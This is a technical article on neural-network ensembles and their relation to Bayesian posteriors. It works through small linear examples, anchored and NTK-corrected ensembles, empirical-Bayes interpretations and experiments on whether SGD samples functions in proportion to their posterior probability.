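# Neural-network ensembles, Bayesian posteriors and shared errors

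## Hypotheses, priors, posteriors and ensembles

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task and used together, usually by averaging their predictions. The practice is older than deep learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) traces it to Hansen and Salamon, who showed in 1990 that committees of neural networks outperform their individual members, and to Leo Breiman's bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data. Practitioners first used ensembles to improve accuracy. After 2017, it also became common to treat disagreement among the members on a given input as a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, and agreement as a reason to trust it.

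Whether to trust agreement among an ensemble's members depends on the distribution they are sampled from. The usual standard of comparison is the Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over all the functions that a network could compute, given the data.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it. In the simplest design, which Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out, the input passes through a series of layers, and layer $i$ computes

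$$l_i = s_i(W_i\, l_{i-1} + b_i)$$

from the output of the layer before it. The matrix $W_i$ multiplies that output, the vector $b_i$ shifts it, and a fixed nonlinear function $s_i$ (one that replaces negative numbers by zero, for instance) acts on the result. The entries of all these matrices and vectors are the weights, here written together as $w$. The architecture is the rest: the number of layers, their sizes, the way they connect. An architecture with a particular $w$ filled in computes one input-output function, $f_w$, and such a function is what the word *hypothesis* means in what follows.

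Several weight settings can compute the same function, so counting weight settings can overcount hypotheses. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes $w$ but not $f_w$. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives such permutations, and certain rescalings, as reasons why the map from weights to functions is many-to-one.

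Training begins from random weights. A loss $L(w, D)$ adds up, over the training data $D$, how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels, and gradient descent then repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t, D),$$

which moves the weights a short distance (set by $\eta$) in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the order of the data is a further source of chance. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices, and runs with different seeds usually end at different weights, often at different functions too.

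They can end at different functions because the training data seldom single one out. Miani gives a toy dataset of the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (10, 100), which almost anyone would continue as $x^2$. But $x^2 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-10)$ passes through the same four points, and at $x = 5$ it equals −95, while $x^2$ equals 25. Both functions fit the data equally well, so the preference for $x^2$ must come from something other than the data. Large networks have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) cites work that found long valleys in the loss, along which the loss hardly rises but the functions make meaningfully different predictions on test data.

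### Bayes' rule over weights and over functions

Bayesian statistics makes the missing preference explicit. Every weight setting receives a probability $p(w)$ before any data arrive: the prior. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw .$$

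The denominator is the same for every $w$, so the posterior is proportional to $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$.

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function they compute, and the rule therefore carries over to functions. On a computer the weights take finitely many values, so one can add up the prior probability of all the settings that compute a function $f$:

$$p(f) = \sum_{w:\, f_w = f} p(w), \qquad p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\, p(f).$$

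Two functions that fit the training labels equally well have the same ratio of probabilities in the posterior as in the prior. If the first is nine times as probable as the second under the prior, it is also nine times as probable under the posterior, however many examples they both fit.

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, a Bayesian does not pick a hypothesis. The prediction is the posterior average (the literature calls it the Bayesian model average),

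$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw ,$$

in which every weight setting contributes its own prediction in proportion to its posterior probability. Where probable hypotheses disagree about $x$, the average spreads over several labels. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, ignorance about which hypothesis is right, and distinguish it from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the noise in the labels that would remain even if the right hypothesis were known. Ordinary training, as Wilson points out, amounts to replacing the whole posterior by a single point. That does little harm when the posterior has one sharp peak and the hypotheses near it predict alike. It can do a good deal when many different functions fit.

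Nobody can compute the integral for a network of realistic size, because it runs over millions of dimensions and the posterior has many separate peaks. A sampler approximates the integral by drawing weights $w_1, \dots, w_J$ from the posterior and averaging the $J$ predictions, but drawing the weights is the hard part. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws from the exact posterior if run long enough, but it takes too much computation for most purposes. Variational inference takes less computation. It fits a simple distribution to the posterior, which commonly covers only the neighbourhood of one peak.

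### From weights to a prior over functions

Few engineers have an opinion about the probable value of an individual weight. The customary prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, chosen for convenience. Many people use it unintentionally when they apply the common penalty on squared weights. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) shows that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight.

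A broad Gaussian prior over weights can still be restrictive over functions. Predictions depend on the prior over functions, which the architecture shapes as much as the Gaussian does. Wilson describes sampling a function from this prior by drawing weights from $p(w)$ and putting them into the architecture. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, do this for the model $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$ with independent Gaussian weights. The slopes and intercepts vary widely, but every draw is a straight line, so a parabola has prior probability zero.

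The induced prior is harder to see in real networks, but experiments can probe it. Wilson and Izmailov gave random weights to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across the whole image, and fed it handwritten digits. Across many draws of the weights, the untrained network's outputs correlated more strongly for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which preprocessing CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. The prior over functions is known exactly in the limit of an infinitely wide hidden layer, where it becomes a Gaussian process. Under this prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with correlations that follow from the architecture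 and the weight variances.

Fortuin (2021) reviews that limit in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* and has more reservations about the usual Gaussian prior than Wilson and Izmailov do. He warns that in high dimensions it forces the posterior onto a thin spherical shell of weight space, which seldom reflects any knowledge of the task. The two positions are compatible, because the digit experiment is good evidence that the prior favours sensible functions over senseless ones but doesn't show how much probability it gives to the correct function when several sensible ones fit.

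### The deep-ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a way to do without all of this machinery. Their recipe starts $M$ networks of one architecture from different random weights and trains each on the full dataset in its own random order. The loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones; the ordinary classification loss qualifies. The ensemble then predicts

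$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{w_m}(y \mid x),$$

and the spread of the members around this average serves as the measure of uncertainty. The recommended $M$ was 5. Bagging made results worse in their experiments, and a likely reason is that a bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the error fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. In another test, networks trained only on digits received images of letters. Adding networks made the averaged predictions less confident, which is desirable for unfamiliar inputs. The letter "I", which looks like a 1, was an exception, and the networks agreed on it most.

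The three researchers called their method non-Bayesian. It has since become the standard of comparison. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a "de facto gold standard" but add that its lead narrows once the individual networks are calibrated, so that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The crash-simulation study is a current example of the method. It uses ten networks, with seeds 0 to 9, and takes a band of two standard deviations around their mean as the uncertainty of the prediction. The benefit does not carry over to every kind of data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) compares five-member ensembles with single networks on classification tasks over graphs. The ensembles assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the test labels than single networks did, compared with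 roughly 20% more on the classic image benchmarks, and ten members did hardly better than five.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains that, under a convex loss, the loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the members' average loss. This guarantee holds in all these settings, but it does not limit how wrong the members may all be together.

Wilson and Izmailov reject the description of neural-network ensembles as non-Bayesian. They treat each member as a point mass at a different peak of the posterior, and the ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior average. Hoffmann and Elster write out the same approximation explicitly and call it crude. Because every member sits at a local peak, even an infinitely large ensemble need not converge to the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argue, however, that a good approximation to the posterior average requires good coverage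 of the hypotheses that contribute most to the integral, not faithful posterior samples.

### Two ways for unanimous networks to be wrong

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues remarked in their original paper that Bayesian uncertainty estimates depend on how closely the computation approximates the posterior and on whether the prior is correct. Discussions of ensembles often conflate the two. How the members are trained affects whether they are distributed like posterior samples, but whether the posterior is right about the world depends on the prior, the likelihood and the data, with or without an ensemble.

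Suppose that ten networks classify a photograph of a heron, and all ten answer "stork" with high confidence. In one case, hypotheses that answer "heron" hold 40% of the posterior probability. Ten independent posterior samples would all miss them with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so the unanimity is strong evidence that training did not sample the posterior. Gradient descent repeatedly found functions that answer "stork" and missed others that the posterior contains. The exact posterior average would have given "heron" substantial probability, so a better sampler would fix the problem.

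Now suppose the stork hypotheses hold 99.9% of the posterior. Ten perfect samples would all agree on the wrong answer about 99% of the time. The ensemble represents the posterior faithfully, but the posterior is wrong, so running HMC for a year would still give "stork" with high confidence. Someone who sees only the ten answers cannot tell this case from the previous one.

A posterior can become confident and wrong if the prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives little or no probability to the truth or anything close to it. If a straight-line model is given data from a parabola, the posterior contracts around the best-fitting line, more tightly with each new point. Wilson and Izmailov describe this as convergence to an erroneous solution. The posterior can also favor a false hypothesis when the prior gives the true one some probability. If both fit the training data, the prior alone determines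 the odds between them, and their predictions differ only on inputs unlike the training data. A difference between training inputs and those met in use is called distribution shift. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues caution that even the exact posterior average is not guaranteed to protect against misspecification under such a shift.

Fortuin offers some evidence that commonly used priors are misspecified. In Bayesian linear models with a misspecified prior, it helps to sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power greater than one, and several groups have found that the same sharpening helps Bayesian neural networks. This evidence is only suggestive, because sharpening could help neural networks for other reasons.

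An ensemble should not necessarily imitate the posterior. Posterior averaging assumes that a single hypothesis is correct, and gives weight to several only because the data have not yet shown which one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues held that ensembles instead *combine* models, and so can be expected to do better when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. Wilson and Izmailov disagree about deep ensembles. They argue that the members are repeated fits of one architecture, so with enough data they should collapse onto one solution, just as the posterior does. If they are right, a deep ensemble gives little protection against a wrong prior.

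Adversarial examples are an unusually sharp test of the second question, whether the posterior is right. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. A standard method is to shift every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. If the resulting mistake is peculiar to one network's weights, other hypotheses that fit the data should not make it, and averaging should remove it. But the alteration may exploit a pattern that predicts the label in the training data. Functions that fit those data well would then tend to rely on the pattern, the posterior would concentrate on such functions, and even perfect posterior samples would all misclassify the same image.

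## When training an ensemble is the same as sampling a posterior

In some linear models, training an ensemble from random starting weights produces exact posterior samples. A model with two weights shows why, and small changes to it show how easily the samples stop being exact.

### A model with two weights

Suppose the model is $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The training data consist of a single example, the input $(1, 1)$ with the noise-free label 2, so any weights that fit it must satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The data do not determine the difference $w_1 - w_2$, which is the model's prediction at the input $(1, -1)$.

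Under this prior, the sum and difference of the weights are independent, so knowing the sum doesn't change the distribution of the difference. The prediction at $(1,-1)$ is that difference, so its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

Now train an ensemble on the same example. Each member starts at its own draw $(a, b)$ from the prior, and gradient descent reduces the squared error $\tfrac12 (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. The gradient is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)\,(1, 1)$, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. The member stops at

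$$(a, b) + \frac{2 - a - b}{2}\,(1, 1) = \left(1 + \frac{a-b}{2},\; 1 - \frac{a-b}{2}\right).$$

Training leaves its prediction at $(1, -1)$ unchanged at $a - b$. Across random starts, $a - b$ has mean 0 and variance 2, the same as under the posterior. The procedure matches the posterior without using Bayes' rule because the random starts are draws from the prior and gradient descent changes only the part of the weights that the data determine.

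Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani proved the general result in a 2017 paper for the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* and called the procedure "sample-then-optimize". *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) states the result for noise-free linear regression with more weights than examples, where drawing weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence is equivalent to drawing them from the posterior.

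Matching the posterior doesn't help if the prior is misspecified. If the true weights are $(10, -8)$, which also sum to 2, the correct answer at $(1,-1)$ is 18, nearly thirteen standard deviations from the posterior mean.

The match also depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose $w_1$ has prior variance 4 and $w_2$ still has variance 1. Under Bayes' rule the less certain weight now takes four fifths of the adjustment, and the posterior prediction at $(1,-1)$ has mean 1.2 and variance 3.2. Gradient descent still splits the adjustment equally, so the ensemble has mean 0 and variance 5. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) use gradient descent to train a Gaussian distribution over the weights of an overparametrised linear model, starting from the prior. Among the distributions with zero training error, training selects the one closest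 to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example each member likewise moves to the nearest point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Moving every draw this way yields the posterior when the prior variances are equal, but generally not when they differ.

Weight decay, a standard practice, completely breaks the match between the ensemble and the posterior. It adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss, which pulls all weights towards zero. The data don't constrain the weights in the direction $(1, -1)$, so the difference $a - b$ shrinks to zero during training. The penalised loss has a single minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 2/(2+\lambda)$, close to $(1, 1)$ for small $\lambda$. Every member ends there and predicts 0 at $(1, -1)$, where the posterior variance is still 2. The penalty corresponds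 to a Gaussian prior, but minimising the penalised loss finds the peak of the posterior instead of a sample, because the result no longer depends on the member's random start.

### Noisy labels

When the labels contain noise, starting each member from random weights is no longer enough to sample the posterior, even without weight decay. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ with prior $N(0, 1)$, and a single observation of it gives $y = 2$ with noise of variance 1. The prior and the observation are equally informative, so the posterior mean is 1, halfway between 0 and 2, and the posterior variance is 1/2. Ordinary training takes every member to $w = 2$ wherever it began, and weight decay matched to the prior and noise takes every member to $w = 1$, so the ensemble's variance is zero in both cases.

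The repair is to randomise the optimisation problem itself. Each member receives its own noisy copy of the label, $2 + \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon \sim N(0,1)$, and the penalty pulls it towards its own draw $w_0$ from the prior instead of towards zero. The member then minimises

$$\tfrac12 (w - 2 - \varepsilon)^2 + \tfrac12 (w - w_0)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{2 + \varepsilon + w_0}{2}.$$

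Its mean is 1 and its variance is $(1 + 1)/4 = 1/2$, both equal to the posterior's. Each member has to keep its $\varepsilon$ fixed throughout training, because noise redrawn at every step would average out.

The recipe works for any linear model with Gaussian prior and noise. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $N(0, I)$ the prior. The member's final weights are

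$$w = w_0 + \Phi^\top (\Phi\Phi^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} (y + \varepsilon - \Phi w_0).$$

With $\sigma = 0$ and the single input $(1,1)$, this gives the two-weight result again. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives the equivalence between the optimisation problem and this kind of closed formula. The idea predates its use in deep learning. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits Papandreou and Yuille with an early version in 2010. It also identifies the procedure with Matheron's rule, which turns joint Gaussian samples into conditional ones and appears in a 1978 book.

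Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, brought a simpler version to neural networks. They call the whole family of methods randomised MAP sampling, where MAP (maximum a posteriori) means the peak of the posterior. Their own variant, anchored ensembling, leaves the labels alone and randomises only the point towards which the penalty pulls each member, its anchor. In the one-weight example this recovers only half of the variance:

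| Training procedure | Final weight | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no penalty | $2$ | 2 | 0 |
| Weight decay towards zero | $1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Random anchor, original label | $(2 + w_0)/2$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| Random anchor, noisy label | $(2 + \varepsilon + w_0)/2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exact posterior | | 1 | 1/2 |

Pearce and colleagues prove that drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would remove the difference. Here the anchors need variance 2 rather than 1, since $2/4 = 1/2$. In general, the right width depends on how tightly the data constrain each combination of weights, which nobody knows in advance for a network. In practice, they therefore draw the anchors from the prior and accept a variance that is usually too small.

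The shortcut introduces no error for a weight that affects predictions elsewhere but not the fit to the training data. Such a weight keeps its full prior variance, as $w_1 - w_2$ did above. Pearce and colleagues argue that these weights are common in networks, for example where a hidden unit is inactive over the whole range of the training inputs. They compared anchored ensembles with an exact Gaussian-process posterior on a dataset of Boston house prices. The two predictive distributions became more similar as the networks grew wider and more numerous, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 hidden units.

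Anchoring had a larger effect on confidence far from the training data. Five-member ensembles trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, were tested on pure noise. They were at least 90% confident on 14.3% of the noise images with weight decay towards zero, 4.5% with no penalty and 0.6% with anchors. Accuracy on the clothing images was 88.0% with anchors and 89.0% with no penalty. These results show that anchoring preserves useful diversity, but they can't show that the members are posterior samples, because the exact posterior wasn't available for comparison.

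The proof does not apply to nonlinear models. *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) tests randomised optimisation on a network small enough for the result to be checked. The network has only two weights and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The distribution of the ensemble members was close to the posterior found by a Markov chain sampler, but not identical to it.

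### Very wide networks

Large networks come back within reach of the linear theory if they are wide enough. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that in the limit of infinite width a first-order expansion around the starting weights $w_0$ describes the whole course of training:

$$f_w(x) = f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

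The network is then a linear model whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$. They also found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearised versions.

Whether such an ensemble samples a posterior depends on two functions of a pair of inputs. The first is the covariance at initialisation, $K(x, x')$, the covariance of the untrained outputs $f_0(x)$ and $f_0(x')$ over random draws of the weights. It defines the Gaussian-process prior of a wide network. The other is the training kernel, which the literature calls the neural tangent kernel:

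$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x').$$

When a gradient step corrects an error at $x'$, the output at $x$ changes in proportion to $\Theta(x, x')$. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel $\Theta$ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

Let $X$ be the training inputs and $y$ their labels. Training on squared error without a penalty takes a member that starts at the function $f_0$ to

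$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The bracket contains the untrained network's errors on the training set, and the kernel determines how much of each correction carries over to $x$. The formula returns $y$ on the training inputs. At other inputs, part of the random function $f_0$ remains, just as $a - b$ did.

The mean over random starts is $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} y$, since $f_0$ averages to zero. Writing the inputs as subscripts, the variance of the members' predictions at $x$ is

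$$K_{xx} - 2\,\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1} K_{Xx} + \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1} K_{XX} \Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}.$$

If $K$ equals $\Theta$, the last term cancels half of the middle one, and what remains is

$$K_{xx} - K_{xX} K_{XX}^{-1} K_{Xx},$$

the variance of a Gaussian-process posterior with prior covariance $K$ and noise-free labels. A constant multiple, $K = c\,\Theta$, works as well. Without such agreement, the expression is not the variance of any posterior of this form.

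In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ and $K$ differ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so the gradient with respect to the final weights is those activations, and this part of $\Theta$ equals $K$. The gradients with respect to the earlier layers add another positive term. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, therefore conclude that a standard deep ensemble has no posterior interpretation even at infinite width. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) repeats the conclusion for infinitely many infinitely wide networks.

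The two-weight model reproduces the fault if every member starts with $w_1$ at a random $a$ and $w_2$ at exactly 0, and training can change both. Here $w_1$ represents the final layer, and $w_2$ represents the earlier layers, which change the output as they train but add no randomness to it at the start. After training on the same example, a member's prediction at $(1,-1)$ is $a$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A Bayesian who took the starting distribution as the prior would be certain that $w_2 = 0$, infer $w_1 = 2$, and predict 2 with no uncertainty. A Bayesian with a standard Gaussian prior on both weights, which corresponds to prior covariance $\Theta$, would predict 0 with variance 2. The ensemble has the same mean as this second posterior but half the variance.

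### Two ways to restore the match

Training only the final layer makes $\Theta$ match $K$. In the small model, $w_2$ then stays at 0 and every member reaches $w_1 = 2$, in agreement with the first Bayesian. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats this as the only case in which gradient descent is exact Bayesian inference, given suitable learning rates, and describes it as fitting the best linear model to random features. With label noise, the sample-then-optimise recipe applies again, as *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) explains. Training only the final layer is a serious limitation, because the earlier layers keep their random initial weights and the network learns no features from the data.

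He and colleagues instead bring the starting distribution into line with $\Theta$. They give each member an additional random function that training can't alter,

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot w^*,$$

where $w^*$ is a second random draw of the weights with all the final-layer entries set to zero. The member's output, both in training and in use, is $f(x) + \delta(x)$. In the wide limit $\delta$ is independent of $f_0$ and has covariance $\Theta - K$, exactly the missing part, so the sum starts with covariance $\Theta$ and ends as a posterior sample. In the small model $\delta$ is $b\,x_2$ with $b$ drawn from $N(0, 1)$. The prediction at $(1,-1)$ becomes $a - b$ again, and its variance returns to 2. For noisy labels they also perturb the targets and penalise each member's distance from its own starting weights.

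The corrected ensemble samples the posterior for a prior with covariance $\Theta$ instead of the usual prior over functions, whose covariance is $K$. The correction changes the prior to suit the training method, but the new prior may not describe the world any better. In practice, as He and colleagues acknowledge, their models will always be misspecified.

In the wide limit, the correction $\delta$ also leaves an infinite ensemble's mean prediction unchanged and only increases the spread. An error in that mean would therefore remain if a Bayesian ensemble replaced the non-Bayesian one, although the reported uncertainty might cover it better.

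Experiments agree with the theory where an exact answer exists. He and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers of 512 units to 20 noisy points from the curve $x \sin x$, and only the corrected ensemble reproduced the variance of the exact posterior for $\Theta$. Standard ensembles were overconfident away from the data. In a larger test, they trained on the first 700,000 records in a dataset of flight delays from 2008 and predicted delays later in the year. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ensembles on flights soon after the training period, but their performance dropped less as the gap grew.

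Their results on images were mixed. They repeated the test in which networks trained on handwritten digits also receive letters, and counted every answer on a letter as an error. Among answers with confidence of 0.6 or more, the corrected ensembles had an error rate over 15% lower than the alternatives, but they made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. When they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and added pictures of house numbers at test time, the correction made no clear difference. In theory, the corrected ensemble should be less confident, which helps only where the standard ensemble was too confident.

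In the wide limit, the gradients that serve as features stay fixed during training, whereas a finite network's features usually change. The squared-error formula also doesn't cover ordinary classification losses, so He and colleagues had to treat classification as regression on the labels. Finding out how often finite, nonlinear networks reach each function therefore requires measurement.

### Point masses at the peaks

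Two other arguments call ordinary deep ensembles Bayesian without assuming great width. One of them is Wilson and Izmailov's reading of the members as point masses at peaks of the posterior. Hoffmann and Elster write the approximation as

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta_{w_m}(w),$$

where $\delta_{w_m}$ puts all its probability on the weights $w_m$. Substituting the mixture into the posterior average turns the integral into the usual average over members.

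This derivation proves that replacing the posterior with equal point masses gives the ensemble formula, but it doesn't bound the error this replacement introduces. In the two-weight model with weight decay, all $M$ points sit at the same peak, which the derivation allows. They all predict 0 at $(1,-1)$ with no spread, although the posterior variance there is 2.

Weighting members equally also loses information about how much posterior probability lies around each peak. Suppose one peak and its surroundings hold 90% of the probability and another peak holds 10%, but half of all random starts lead to each. A large ensemble then gives the two peaks about equal votes, and adding members brings the split closer to 50:50, not 90:10. The reading does require members to land on peaks, but it doesn't require the share of members at each peak to match the posterior probability around it.

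Hoffmann and Elster partly fix this by replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian, whose width they compute after training. They treat only the last layer's weights as random to obtain a closed formula. This change increases the epistemic uncertainty and, to a good approximation, leaves the average prediction unchanged. It still weights the Gaussians equally, so it corrects for the width of the peaks but not for how often training finds them.

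### A prior fitted to the data

The other argument, in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025), makes the stronger claim that deep ensembles compute an exact posterior average, not an approximate one. In empirical Bayes the statistician learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand, commonly by choosing the prior that maximises the marginal likelihood $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule. This is the average, under the prior, of the probability that each weight setting gives to the training labels.

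The likelihood averaged over the prior can't exceed the maximum likelihood, and it equals the maximum only if all of the prior's mass lies on weights that attain it. If any distribution may serve as the prior, the best choices are therefore exactly the distributions over maximum-likelihood weights. The likelihood is constant on these weights, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. If training brings all $M$ ensemble members to maximum likelihood, the distribution with mass $1/M$ on each member is one of these optimal priors. It is also its own posterior, so averaging over the members is exact posterior averaging.

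The mathematics is correct under its assumptions, which include that the likelihood has an attainable maximum and that the members reach it. But the result hardly constrains where the members lie within the set of maximisers. In the two-weight model, every distribution on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ is an optimal prior. These include the ensemble with variance 2, an ensemble whose members are all at $(1, 1)$, and a single network at $(1001, -999)$, which predicts 2000 at the input $(1,-1)$.

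Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many optimal priors whenever the likelihood has more than one maximiser, and that their theorem gives no criterion for choosing the one with the best uncertainty. They also acknowledge that one could object that such priors trivialise Bayesian inference. The objection seems right, because the prior normally ranks hypotheses that fit equally well, whereas here the random starts and gradient descent alone determine the ranking. Similarly, in the linear models that Wenger and colleagues study, a point mass is only one of many distributions that minimise the expected loss. They can identify which one training selects because they keep track of the starting distribution.

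The same trained ensemble can count as Bayesian or not, depending on whether the definition requires the prior to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Wild and colleagues concluded in 2024 that, under this requirement, ensembles are Bayesian only if their members train jointly, with a loss term that explicitly encourages diversity. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no contradiction, since their own prior is learned.

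## Whether training finds functions as often as the posterior says

For networks of ordinary width, no theorem shows that an ensemble member is a draw from a posterior with a prior fixed in advance. Several researchers have claimed that each member is close to such a draw. They argue that simple functions occupy so much more of weight space than complex ones that training a network until it fits the data is roughly equivalent to drawing one function from the posterior.

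The claim is that simple functions take up most of an architecture's parameter space, and that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume they take up. The evidence is much stronger for the first part than for the second.

### Why simple functions take up more room

If a network with 10 units in each layer computes the right function, a network 1,000 units wide can compute it using only the first 10 units of each layer. The connections from the other 990 units to those 10 and to the output must be close to zero, but the remaining weights can take almost any value without changing the result. Each layer has 1,000,000 weights, of which only the 10,000 leading into the 10 useful units need particular values. A function that needs all 1,000 units leaves no weights free in this way, so far fewer weight settings compute it.

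In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a theorem based on this kind of count. They consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings in a bounded range that fit $n$ training examples to within a small tolerance. If some network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the true function closely enough, then with high probability the share of new inputs on which the drawn network misses the tolerance is at most of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. With $w = 10$, $d = 2$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about nine million weights.

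An earlier argument comes from information theory. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied to neural networks a bound of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a \tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the prior over functions, $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest program that produces $f$, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The ceiling on a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. It is only a ceiling, and a prior that treated all functions alike would satisfy it too, so the bias has to be measured. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors found it in small networks by sampling random weights.

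All of this concerns weights drawn at random. It applies to trained networks only if training selects similarly among the weights that fit the data.

### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method with small random batches, finds each function about as often as its posterior probability predicts. They fixed a training set and a small test set with two classes, and defined a network's function as the labels it gives to the test inputs. With 100 test images, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ such strings, and a large enough network can produce any of them with zero training error.

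To estimate how often training finds each function, they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from fresh random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, discarded runs that never got that far, and counted the strings. Their tasks were these:

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, even or odd | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 |
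| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | The same, and convolutional networks | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | Recurrent network (LSTM) | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere measurements | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 |

Mingard and colleagues gave every function that fits the training data a likelihood of 1 and every other function 0, so the posterior probability of a function that fits is proportional to its prior probability. Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so they replaced the network with its infinite-width Gaussian process. With squared-error loss, they could sample the posterior of that process directly and use the sign of each real-valued output as the label. With the ordinary classification loss, they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation.

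The agreement was closest on the digits with squared error, with a million functions drawn by each method. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Each function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$. Mean test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

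To see the rest of the range, they flipped labels in the test strings at random and estimated the posterior probability of each resulting string. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. Good generalisation requires such a steep fall because there are so many bad functions: more than half of all strings have between 47 and 53 errors, while only 166,751 have three or fewer.

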